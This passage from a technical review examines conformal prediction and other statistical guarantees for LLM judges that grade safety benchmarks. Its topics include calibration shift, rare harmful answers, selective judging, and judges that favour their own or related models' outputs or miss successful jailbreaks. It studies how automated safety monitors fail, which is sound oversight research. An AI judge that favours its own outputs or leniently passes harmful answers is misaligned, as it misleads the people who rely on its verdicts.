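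Sheng and colleagues ran one test without a random split. They calibrated on SummEval and tested on DialSumm, then did the reverse. The judges, prompt template, four qualities and rating scale stayed the same, and only the kind of text and its human ratings changed. The table gives the range of coverage across the three judges before rounding.

| Quality | Calibrated on SummEval, tested on DialSumm | Calibrated on DialSumm, tested on SummEval |
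|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 47% to 79% | 27% to 54% |
| Consistency | 18% to 24% | 38% to 67% |
| Coherence | 72% to 93% | 48% to 57% |
| Relevance | 82% to 87% | 78% to 83% |

Only one of the 24 combinations reached 90% coverage, though six did after rounding. Coverage fell most for consistency. With random splits inside DialSumm, all seven regression methods had covered at least 80% of the consistency ratings with every judge. The intervals from SummEval were less than 0.6 points wide, about a third as wide as R2CCP's intervals when it was calibrated on DialSumm. Sheng and colleagues observe that coverage tended to stay higher when the calibration labels were roughly balanced. SummEval's consistency ratings probably cluster near the top of the scale, so the intervals learned from them are narrow and miss most of the lower ratings in DialSumm.

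A random split is a useful check on the software and shows how wide the intervals would be under ideal conditions, but it can't show whether human labels from one source are valid for answers from another. Developers rely on that assumption in practice, and some newer methods explicitly depend on it. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal calibration to decide how much weight each item on a grading checklist gets. It calibrates on about 2,000 labeled judgments from one collection and applies the weights to five other benchmarks, on the grounds that the collection spans many domains. The swap between two sets of summaries is a reason to check that argument with labels from the target benchmark.

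### Interval width as a warning sign

If intervals are wider for answers that the judge gets wrong, a developer could accept the scores with narrow intervals and send the rest to human raters, as Gupta and Kumar (2026) recommend in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*. They collected scores from four judges on 240 SummEval summaries and rounded the average human ratings to whole numbers. Each interval is the judge's score plus or minus a fixed margin q. Over 20 random splits, all 16 combinations of judge and quality reached at least 90% coverage.

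When Gupta and Kumar pooled all judges and qualities, the number of ratings in an interval correlated at 0.576 with the judge's actual error. Within a single quality the correlation was much weaker: 0.34 for consistency, 0.16 for coherence, 0.15 for fluency and −0.01 for relevance. The pooled figure therefore mostly shows that some combinations of judge and quality have both larger errors and wider intervals, and it is little help in choosing which summaries to recheck.

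For a given judge, quality and calibration set, q is the same for every summary, so two summaries with the same score always get intervals of the same size, even if one is harder to judge. Gupta and Kumar also found that different judges tend to give wide intervals to the same summaries, which they take as a sign that those summaries are difficult. But judges that give similar scores would produce the same pattern. A method such as CQR or R2CCP, which uses the judge's probabilities for every rating, has a better chance of identifying hard cases.

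Width also depends on how the method treats the judge's bias. Gupta and Kumar conclude that judges are unreliable on fluency and consistency, where their intervals contained an average of about 4.9 ratings, compared with about 3.0 for relevance and 3.9 for coherence. On the same dataset, Sheng and colleagues used R2CCP and got their narrowest intervals for fluency and consistency. GPT-4o mini, a judge in both studies, gives raw fluency scores that are about 2 points too low, so a margin around the raw score has to be very wide. The human ratings used for calibration are nearly all high, so R2CCP, which learns from them, puts a narrow interval near the top of the scale.

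The narrow interval isn't evidence of a good judge either, because if almost every human rating is close to 5, an interval near 5 will cover most of them without using the judge. Sheng and colleagues didn't test an interval built from the calibration labels alone, so their results don't show how much of the narrowness comes from the judges. The same problem would arise on a safety benchmark where nearly all answers are harmless.

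### Image judges and the use of a 3-point interval

In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) used three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to judge 5,717 answers to questions and tasks involving images. The answers spanned 14 categories, and each had one human rating. Over ten random splits, R2CCP with the judge LLaVA-Critic-7B covered 90.0% of the human ratings with an average interval width of 3.05 points. CQR covered 99.6% with an average width of 3.95 points, and after rounding, every CQR interval covered the full range from 1 to 5.

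R2CCP reached its target here even though Kumar and colleagues trained its network on the calibration answers. A small network with only five inputs is unlikely to overfit much to about 2,900 answers, so this result is consistent with the explanation above for the shortfall on ROSCOE.

An interval 3 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5 always contains the ratings 2, 3 and 4. It can rule out a 1 or a 5, but it can't place the answer on one side of a cutoff between 2 and 4. If a developer counts ratings of 4 and 5 as harmful, for instance, every such interval contains both harmful and harmless ratings, and a person still has to check the answer. Rounding widened the intervals in this study, raising their average width to 3.60 and coverage to 98.1%. Kumar and colleagues report that 68.8% of the rounded intervals spanned more than three quarters of the scale. Given that average width, those intervals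 must have covered the whole scale from 1 to 5.

Interval width varied a lot by task. When Kumar and colleagues calibrated each category separately, it ranged from 2.08 points for judgments of image aesthetics to 3.50 for questions about infographics. On a separate set of 8,726 image captions, the same judge and method gave intervals only 0.68 points wide with 89.9% coverage. An interval that narrow contains at most one whole-number rating, so it would usually settle which side of a cutoff an answer is on. Kumar and colleagues attribute the narrower intervals to the simpler task and the cleaner labels, which average several people's ratings, but the comparison can't separate the two effects because the datasets differ in both respects. The choice of judge also matters. LLaVA-Critic's scores correlated at 0.91 with the human ratings of captions, while those of Phi-4, a model twice its size,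 correlated at only 0.13.

A judge with wide intervals can still be useful to a developer who only needs to know which of two answers is better. Among the 14 categories, LLaVA-Critic's scores correlated best with human ratings on chart questions (0.51), where its intervals were 3.08 points wide.

The most worrying result for safety work is that all three judges overrated the answers that people had rated 1, by 0.9 to 2.0 points on average. Coverage for those answers fell to 88.9%. These answers were poor rather than harmful, but if safety judges are similarly lenient with the most harmful answers, intervals will miss most often on those answers, where errors are most serious.

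### Intervals from several judges

Combining judges has not yet produced clearly better intervals. When Kumar and colleagues gave R2CCP the rating probabilities from all three image judges, its intervals averaged 3.14 points wide, compared with 2.85 for the best judge alone. They suggest that the weaker judges added more noise than information.

Liu averages the judges' intervals and then calibrates the result. Using the same three judges as Sheng and colleagues, Liu reports more stable estimates on SummEval and ROSCOE, but the reported numbers give little support to this claim. Liu proves that the final intervals cover at least 90%, but with CHR they covered only 74.0% on CosmosQA. The splits were again random, so a correct final calibration would have raised average coverage to about 90% even if the original intervals were poor.

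Most of Liu's multi-judge results are also within about a point of the plain average of the three single-judge results. For CHR on CosmosQA, multi-judge coverage is 74.0%, and the three judges' separate rates of 73.1%, 76.5% and 72.7% average 74.1%. These results are hard to reconcile with a calibration step that adjusts coverage toward 90%. Liu presents the 74.0% as an improvement on the weakest judge, but averaging the three rates could never give a result below the weakest judge's.

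## From intervals on single answers to a bound on a benchmark score

A safety benchmark reports an average over thousands of answers, so a developer with an interval for each answer will want to combine them. Even if each interval has 90% coverage, averaging their lower ends and their upper ends does not give an interval with a 90% chance of containing the true mean.

Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, humans give a rating of 1 to nine in ten answers and a rating of 5 to the rest. Suppose also that the interval for every answer contains only the rating 1. These intervals have 90% coverage, and averaging them gives an interval that also contains only 1. The true mean is 1.4, so on a large benchmark the averaged interval is almost certain to miss it.

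The averaged interval can also be much too wide. If the judge scores each answer one point too high or one point too low, independently and with equal probability, each answer needs an interval 2 points wide. Over 5,000 answers, though, the errors nearly cancel, and the judge's mean is usually within 0.03 points of the true mean. Coverage doesn't measure whether the judge's errors cancel, and the error in the mean depends on this.

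### A crude bound on the mean

Coverage implies a bound on the mean if the rating scale has a minimum and a maximum. Suppose the scale runs from a to b and the interval for each answer lies within it.

1. If the interval contains the human rating, the rating is at most the interval's upper end.
2. If the interval misses, the rating is still at most b, which is above the upper end by no more than b − a.
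3. Averaging over all answers, the true mean is at most the average upper end plus (b − a) times the share of answers missed.
4. The expected share of misses is at most α, so on average the true mean is at most the average upper end plus α(b − a).

By the same argument, the mean is at least the average lower end minus α(b − a). With intervals 2 points wide on a scale from 1 to 5 and α = 0.1, the mean is known only to within about 1.4 points either way, with 1 point coming from half the width and 0.4 from the misses. A slightly sharper version of step 2 lowers this to 1.2, because an interval 2 points wide has an upper end of at least 3, so a miss can add at most 2 points. Some allowance for misses is still necessary, because in the first example above the true mean is exactly 0.4 points above the average upper end.

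For yes-or-no verdicts the range is 1, so the allowance is α. The judge in the first section flagged 12% of 5,000 answers when 9% were harmful, and 6.6% of its verdicts were wrong. With a 90% target, the conformal method would return each verdict unchanged, and the bound on the true rate would run from 2% to 22%. The judge's rate is only 3 points too high because its misses offset some of its false alarms, but the bound has to allow for errors that all go in one direction.

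Step 4 holds on average, but coverage varies from one calibration set to another, so a single benchmark run can have more misses than the target allows. In *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023) show that when no scores tie, the distribution of misses depends only on the numbers of calibration and test answers. With 200 calibration answers, 5,000 test answers and a 90% target, the share of misses stays below about 14% in 95% of cases. Using 14% in the bound raises the margin from 1.4 to about 1.55 points. Gazin and colleagues also give a bound that holds for every α at once, so a developer can choose α after looking at the widths. In this example, that bound allows for up to 20% misses.

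*Batch Predictive Inference* (Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban, 2024) constructs an interval for the mean itself. One simple approach is to widen the interval for each answer until all the intervals are probably right at once, but for 5,000 answers and a 90% target this requires more than 50,000 calibration answers. Another is to treat each block of 5,000 answers as one example, which requires 45,000 calibration answers. The paper's own method can work with fewer calibration answers than test answers. Under exchangeability, every possible ranking of the test scores among the calibration scores is equally likely. The method excludes the most extreme 10% of these rankings and reports the lowest and highest means that the remaining rankings allow.

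If the score is the human rating minus the judge's rating, the result is an interval for the judge's average error, and therefore for the benchmark mean. This method, like prediction-powered inference (explained in a later section), needs human labels for answers exchangeable with the rest of the benchmark.

### When harmful answers are rare

As noted in the first section, intervals can reach their coverage target and still miss every harmful answer. If 1% of a system's answers are harmful, a method that always predicts "harmless" has 99% marginal coverage but covers none of the harmful answers.

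The crude bound is still correct in this case, but it isn't very informative. With a 90% target, it puts the true rate between 0% and 10%. A second system with 5% harmful answers would get the same range, so the benchmark couldn't show that the second system is five times as likely to give a harmful answer.

Real classifiers have a milder version of the problem. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) ran standard conformal prediction on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. Coverage was 89.8% overall, close to the 90% target, but it was 99.2% for flamingos and 50.8% for water jugs. They also cite earlier experiments on unbalanced data in which the method covered the common class too often and the rare class not often enough.

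### Separate calibration for harmful answers

Class-conditional conformal prediction guarantees coverage for each true label separately. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved that it works whenever the examples are exchangeable. The developer doesn't know the true label of a new answer, so the method tests each possible label in turn:

1. Give each label a nonconformity score of one minus the probability that the judge assigns to it.
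2. Compute one cutoff from the harmful calibration answers alone and another from the harmless ones.
3. For a new answer, include "harmful" in the prediction set if its score is at most the harmful cutoff, and include "harmless" if its score is at most the harmless cutoff.

The earlier proof then applies to the harmful answers on their own. With a 95% target, they have 95% coverage however rare they are.

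This also gives a better bound on a low benchmark rate. Let H be the share of answers whose prediction set includes "harmful", alone or with "harmless". On average, at least 95% of the harmful answers have such a set, so the true rate is at most H/0.95. If H is 3%, this bound is about 3.2%. With only marginal coverage of 95%, the true rate could be as high as 8%.

The difficulty is finding enough harmful answers to label. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19, by the formula in the second section. With fewer, every prediction set includes "harmful" and H is 100%. If 1% of answers are harmful, a developer has to label about 1,900 random answers to get 19 harmful ones on average, and about 2,700 to be 95% sure of getting at least 19. Even with 19, the true coverage of harmful answers has about a one in seven chance of being below 90%.

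Having people check only the answers that the judge flags saves labels and finds harmful answers quickly, but it leaves out the harmful answers that the judge missed. Those have the highest nonconformity scores, so without them the harmful cutoff would be too low and the guarantee would fail.

A benchmark with many hazard categories needs even more labels if each category is to have its own guarantee. Ding and colleagues reduce the number of labels needed by grouping classes with similar score distributions and computing one cutoff for each group. The guarantee then holds for each group, but only approximately for each class within it. Classes with too few examples to be grouped get a cutoff computed from all the data, so the rarest kinds of harm would again have no guarantee of their own.

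Calibrating on the common class alone is much easier. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 legitimate emails to limit false alarms in phishing detection to 1%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the classifier, the conformal cutoff lowered the false alarm rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, while the share of malicious emails detected fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, detection fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores, which left few possible cutoffs. Averaging three runs produced 105 distinct scores and raised detection to 73.2%.

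A safety developer could use the same method to limit false alarms, since harmless answers are easy to collect. The method doesn't limit the share of harmful answers the judge misses, which is usually the more serious error in a safety benchmark.

### What no method can guarantee

Ideally, an interval would have 90% coverage for the particular answer in front of the reader. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2012, *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*) show that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. A method that guarantees coverage at essentially every input, whatever the distribution, must produce intervals of infinite expected length if the labels can be any number and each exact input has probability zero.

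Ratings on a fixed scale can't have infinite intervals, but Vovk proves a corresponding result for a finite list of labels: each label must appear in the prediction set with probability at least 1 − α. On a five-point scale with 90% coverage, the sets would contain at least 4.5 ratings on average, even with an excellent judge. This is because the calibration set almost certainly doesn't contain the exact input being rated, so we can't rule out from the data that people would rate it very differently from similar answers.

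The theorems don't apply to inputs that occur repeatedly. If a method uses only the judge's whole-number score from 1 to 5, there are five possible inputs, and a developer can calibrate separately for each one. This gives coverage for, say, all answers the judge rated 2, but that coverage is still an average over many different texts.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, propose a weaker requirement, coverage of 1 − α in every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the data. A simple way to meet it is to aim for marginal coverage of 1 − αδ. Misses then make up at most αδ of all answers, so even if they all fell in one subgroup of share δ, they would be at most a share α of that subgroup.

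To get 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 1% of the answers, the marginal target has to be 99.95%, which takes at least 1,999 calibration answers. Barber and colleagues prove that, when each individual input has probability zero, no method with this guarantee can give intervals much shorter on average than those from raising the marginal target in this way.

A developer can guarantee coverage for a short list of subgroups chosen in advance by calibrating each one separately or, if they overlap, by using the widest interval from the subgroups that contain the answer. For example, *C-SafeQA* has 22 prompt styles and would need at least 418 labels in total for 95% coverage within each style, or 1,672 for 95% coverage within each combination of style and graded system. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists guarantees for chosen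 groups and for true labels among the partial workarounds for the impossibility results.

### Letting the judge decide only when it is confident

Selective judging uses the judge's verdict only where its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the other answers to humans. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, introduced a version for language-model judges with a guarantee of agreement with human raters. Their judge picks the better of two answers, and they choose the threshold as follows:

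1. Start with a high confidence threshold and count the disagreements with human raters among the calibration examples above it.
2. Compute an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate from the binomial distribution.
3. Lower the threshold step by step for as long as this bound stays at or below α.

The judge then disagrees with humans on at most a share α of the examples it decides, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. Here δ is the accepted chance of drawing a calibration set for which this bound fails. The conformal guarantee instead averages over calibration sets. For α = δ = 10%, the test needs at least 22 confident calibration examples, and 22 are enough only if the judge agrees with humans on all of them.

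The share of examples that the judge can decide depends on how well its confidence tracks its errors. Jung and colleagues found that judges were overconfident, whether they measured confidence by the probability the judge gave its verdict or by asking the judge how confident it was. They instead gave the judge sample decisions from several human raters, asked it to predict each rater's choice, and averaged the results. On one dataset this cut GPT-4's average gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 to 10 percentage points. They also used cheaper judges first and passed an example to a stronger judge only when the cheaper one wasn't confident.

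On summaries of online posts, with 500 calibration examples and a 90% agreement target, these judges decided 56% of the examples. They met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits, as the theory predicts for δ = 10%. GPT-4 alone met it in 47.5% of splits when its threshold was based on the observed disagreement rate without allowing for sampling error.

In the test most relevant to safety benchmarks, Jung and colleagues split a set of chatbot comparisons into two parts with no graded systems in common, calibrated on one part and tested on the other.

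| Target agreement | Average agreement | Share decided by judges | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 73.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 91.4% | 92.5% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 72.1% | 90.8% |
| 85% | 85.2% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 90% | 90.1% | 31.8% | 90.7% |

The judges kept their promised agreement on the new systems. The main cost was that they decided fewer examples: 55% at the 85% target, compared with 63% when the same systems appeared in both parts. This is encouraging evidence that a threshold can carry over to new systems, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Both parts came from the same collection of ordinary chats, so the new systems may have differed little from the old ones. The human labels also recorded which answer people preferred, and a threshold for preferences might not work for harm. (SCOPE, a later method for pairwise judging, comes up in the section on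 distribution shift.)

### Choosing among many answers

In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (August 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues extend selective judging to cases where the judge picks the best of 5, 10 or 20 answers. With many candidates, the judge spreads its probability among them, and high confidence becomes a less reliable sign that humans would agree. The researchers therefore first use conformal prediction to choose a shortlist that contains the human favorite with, say, 90% probability. The judge then picks one answer from the shortlist, but only if that answer's lead over the runner-up exceeds a calibrated threshold.

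If the shortlist includes the favorite at least 90% of the time, and the judge's pick agrees with humans at least 90% of the time when it does, overall agreement should be at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. This step needs an extra assumption because the shortlist's 90% is only marginal coverage, an average over all cases. The shortlist might leave out the favorite more often when the judge is confident. Li and colleagues assume it doesn't and report tests that support the assumption.

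One of their four datasets, HH-RLHF, contains human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows results for ten candidates per prompt and an 81% target, using their default scoring rule.

| Judge | Method | Share decided | Average agreement | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | No threshold | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | One stage | 39% | 82% | 68.3% |
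| Llama-3-8B | Two stages | 49% | 87% | 96.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | No threshold | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | One stage | 58% | 86% | 79.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Two stages | 72% | 90% | 97.1% |

The two-stage method looks clearly better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because some of these figures are inconsistent. For GPT-OSS-120B with one stage, Li and colleagues report average agreement of 86% and a standard deviation of 1.3 points between splits. Agreement could then fall below 81% in at most about 8% of splits, whatever the shape of the distribution, but the reported success rate implies that it did so in about 21%.

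The results also provide little evidence about safety verdicts, because the judge had to find the answer that people liked best, and that answer is still harmful if all ten are. Li and colleagues note that rating scales and factual checks may need a different procedure.

### How far off the benchmark rate can be

A developer can apply the same threshold method to harm verdicts and have people label every answer the judge leaves undecided. Suppose the judge decides a share c of the answers and disagrees with the reference label on at most a share α of those. Human labels add no error by definition, so wrong verdicts make up at most cα of the whole benchmark. Each wrong verdict changes the count of harmful answers by one. The reported rate is therefore off by at most cα, and by less if some false alarms and misses cancel. On a rating scale, the mean is off by at most cα times the scale's range.

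If the judge decides 60% of 5,000 answers and the limit on disagreement, α, is 10%, the rate can be off by up to 6 points. People still have to label the other 2,000 answers. If they labeled 2,000 random answers instead and ignored the judge, the usual 95% interval around a 9% rate would be plus or minus 1.3 points. Selective judging gives a tighter bound only if α is about 2% or less. To show with 90% confidence that disagreement is within 2%, the developer needs at least 114 calibration answers on which the judge is confident, with no disagreements among them.

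Rare harm is a problem here too, because α limits the average disagreement over all the answers that the judge decides. If 1% of answers are harmful, a judge that confidently calls everything harmless disagrees with humans on only 1% of answers. With a large enough calibration set, it would pass a 2% limit and decide every answer. The benchmark would report a harm rate of 0%, and the 1-point error would be within the 2-point bound. To prevent this, the developer has to separately limit the share of harmful answers that the judge calls harmless, which again requires enough labeled harmful answers to estimate that share.

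## Judge errors that depend on the graded system

The conformal guarantee doesn't hold when developers grade a new system with a judge whose errors they measured only on older ones. Judges' errors vary between systems, sometimes enough to change a ranking. A valid interval for a system without human labels therefore needs labels from many earlier systems, and extra labels from a few aren't enough.

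### Independence and exchangeability

A judge isn't independent of the system it grades if, for example, the same company trained both. Conformal prediction doesn't need this independence. If the calibration answers are a random sample of the new system's answers, the judge's bias toward that system only widens the interval, like any other consistent bias.

Suppose a judge's harm ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 are usually within half a point of the human ratings, but drop by a further 2 points when it grades answers from its own model family. If the calibration answers came from that family, q would be about 2.5, and the interval would still contain 90% of the human ratings for the family's answers. Calibrating on answers from other systems would give a q of about 0.5, and the interval would miss nearly all of those ratings.

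Statistical independence between answers is a separate matter. It can fail while exchangeability holds, and it can hold while exchangeability fails:

- A developer picks one system at random and draws 201 answers from it. The judge's leniency toward that system affects all 201 errors, so one large error makes another more likely. The errors are dependent, but they are exchangeable because their order carries no information. Any 200 of them can calibrate an interval for the last.
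- A developer takes 200 answers from system A and one from system B. The errors can be fully independent, but they come from different distributions. If the judge's errors are always below 1 point on A and above 2 points on B, the interval never contains the human rating for B, however many answers from A people label.

### Ten systems in one calibration set

When a developer pools labels from many systems, prediction intervals can reach their target marginal coverage and still fail completely on one system, just as they can on the harmful answers.

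Suppose people label 100 answers from each of ten systems. The judge errs by less than 1 point on every answer from nine of the systems, but rates harm 2 to 4 points too low on the tenth. For 90% coverage, q is the 901st smallest of the 1,000 nonconformity scores. The nine systems account for the 900 smallest, so q is the smallest error on the tenth system, a little over 2 points. The intervals then meet the 90% target across all ten systems, but they contain the human rating for every answer from the nine systems and only about 1% of the answers from the tenth.

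Labeling more answers in the same proportions would not help. The misses can be concentrated in the tenth system because its share of the pool is as large as the permitted share of misses, α. If a system supplies a share s of the answers, its own coverage can fall to about 1 − α/s. With a 90% target and five systems that supply equal shares, each system is guaranteed about 50% coverage. With twenty such systems, two could have no coverage at all.

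If people have labeled answers from the system being graded, the developer can calibrate on those alone, as with any other subgroup. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) explains why pooling fails for a new "subject", here a graded system without labels. If any earlier subject supplied two or more observations, the new subject's observation is not exchangeable with the pool, because observations from the same subject can be more alike than observations from different subjects.

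### Judges grading their own answers

How much this matters depends on how much judges' errors differ between systems. The best-known difference is self-preference, which *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines as a model favoring its own outputs over texts by people and other models. A model can meet this definition without having any concept of itself, or even recognizing the text as its own.

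A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so later work has tried to separate bias from quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of the self-preference of capable models was justified. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they favored their own answers more than weaker models did. Having the judge write out a long chain of reasoning before its verdict reduced unjustified self-preference.

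A judge may approve its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, and it might then approve another system's wrong answer too. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared judges' votes on their own answers with their votes on another model's answers. Only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant, though these made up 89.6% of the total self-preference by probability. The cause matters for explaining the bias but much less for a prediction interval, because a judge that fails on the same problems as the graded system will make unusual errors on that system whether or not it favors its own text.

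*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured the bias on verdicts that could be checked objectively. Twelve models each judged whether code written by all twelve passed 5,685 tests. For the tests that a system's code failed, the researchers counted how often each judge said it had passed. GPT-5 made this mistake 20 times as often on its own code as on code from unrelated models. The ratio was 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so a judge with high overall accuracy can still make errors that are concentrated on one system.

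Part of GPT-5's ratio may arise because a better programmer's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the problems by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and zero in the easiest group. The bias was much weaker on a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. The ratios there ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two of the twelve were significantly above 1.

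The same study examined scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations where judges check each answer against criteria written by people. The reference scores came from a majority vote of five models. The table shows how far a judge's score for a system was from the reference score, in points out of 100, after subtracting the judge's average error across all twelve systems.

| Judge | Error on its own score | Most overrated system | Most underrated system |
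|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +10.9 | Itself, +10.9 | GPT-5, −12.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.1 | Llama 4 Scout, +4.4 | GPT-5, −7.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.2 | Gemma 3 4B, +3.3 | GPT-5, −3.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | +0.2 | Llama 4 Maverick, +0.7 | Gemma 3 4B, −0.5 |
| GPT-5 | +4.6 | Itself, +4.6 | Gemma 3 27B, −2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.5 | GPT-5, +1.9 | Qwen3 4B, −3.9 |

Gemma 3 4B's errors when grading itself and when grading GPT-5 differ by 23 points, so an error range learned from one system would be badly wrong for the other. Self-preference explains only some of this variation. Eight of the twelve judges underrated GPT-5 more than any other system, and most of those eight didn't overrate themselves by much. The four judges other than GPT-5 in the middle and bottom rows were also on the reference panel, which pulls the reference toward their verdicts and probably makes their errors look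 smaller.

### Judges grading their own family

A developer can avoid self-preference by never letting a model grade itself, but some of the bias extends to related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare answers from every pair of families. No judge saw its own answers. The study used 194 prompts, six pairs of families, two presentation orders and four judges, which gave 9,312 judgments.

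Awuni and colleagues measured family bias by taking one family's answers at a time and comparing the support they got from that family's judge with the support they got from the other three judges. The bias was 7.6 percentage points for both Qwen and Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, with an average of 6.7. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families gives a bias of 16 points for Qwen and about zero for Yi. That difference mostly reflects quality, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

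Human verdicts on a subset of the comparisons didn't explain away the family effect, although the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items. Familiarity may explain much of the effect. Judges assigned each token of a same-family answer about twice the probability they assigned to tokens from other families, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that familiarity causes the effect.

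### Errors shared by unrelated models

Models from different companies also make similar mistakes, so choosing a judge from another company doesn't remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

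Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This method gives a weaker model credit whenever it makes the same mistake as the judge and takes credit from a stronger model whenever it correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong. Judges therefore overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company, and underrated stronger ones. This matches the underrating of GPT-5 on HealthBench. The researchers recommend using correct answers to calibrate error measures for each pair of judge and graded model, as an ordinary conformal interval also requires.

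Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are beyond what their accuracy would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Similarity between two models was measured by comparing how often they choose the same option on multiple-choice questions with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Nine judges decided, without an answer key, whether 39 models had correctly answered 8,707 questions in free text. The scores each judge gave correlated with its similarity to the models it graded, at 0.84 on average. Some correlation is legitimate, because better models are more similar to good judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, and still statistically significant for every judge.

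Judge errors that depend on the graded system can reverse a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, but on the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B had answered 41% correctly and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which could make an independent judge harder to find over time.

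These studies tested knowledge and reasoning, so they provide little direct evidence about harm. A similar failure is plausible in safety grading. If neither the graded system nor the judge can identify a chemistry answer as dangerous, the system is more likely to give it and the judge is more likely to rate it safe.

### Differences between systems in safety grading

The most direct safety evidence suggests smaller differences between systems, although it covers few of them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) had people label 600 answers to attempts to get help with weapons or cyberattacks. The automated judge missed 24.7% of the successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% of those on Grok 4.3. It wrongly flagged as successful 4.6% of the unsuccessful attacks on Gemini and under 3% of those on each of the other systems. Miss rates varied much more by subject,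 from 11.4% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology. Timm and colleagues conclude that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between systems.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The study reports no miss rates for the other two systems, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, because they rarely gave harmful answers. For Gemini and Grok, the researchers chose equal numbers of answers that the judge had and hadn't flagged, and the published rates appear to be unweighted. Such a sample can make different miss rates look alike. The published figures imply that roughly 96% of the flagged answers and 30% of the unflagged ones were successful attacks. If those shares held for two systems, the judge would miss 42% of the successful attacks on a system where it flags 30% of answers, and 74% on one where it flags 10%.

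MLCommons is more cautious about its later benchmark, where relative grading depends on the judge making similar errors for each system. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the judge passed 16.4% of hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. MLCommons considers the judge stable enough for relative grading, but warns that its errors may vary between systems and so may not cancel in every comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same correction to two systems can reverse their comparison if the judge's Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) differs between them.

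Recalibrating the judge could reduce such differences. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as miscalibration on a group of answers, such as those from models in the judge's own family, and corrects many groups at once. In tests on pairwise preferences, the method reduced the error for groups the researchers had specified and for others they hadn't. Its guarantee holds for a group if the available representation of the answers captures that group's pattern of errors, and checking this for a new system requires labels.

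### One system as one calibration example

Hierarchical conformal prediction gives a guarantee for answers from a system that nobody has labeled. It treats the earlier systems as a sample from a population of systems and assumes that the new one comes from the same population. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, developed the method for cases such as pupils in classrooms, where a researcher wants to predict the test score of a pupil from a new classroom. With K calibration systems, it works as follows:

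1. Compute a nonconformity score for every labeled answer.
2. Give each system a total weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its answers.
3. Give the remaining weight of 1/(K + 1) to an infinite score, which stands for the new system.
4. Sort the scores and find the smallest one, T, at which the running total of the weights reaches 1 − α.
5. For a new answer, report every label with a score of at most T.

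The proof assumes hierarchical exchangeability instead of ordinary exchangeability. This means that reordering the systems, or the answers within any one system, wouldn't change the joint distribution. Answers from the same system can depend on each other to any degree.

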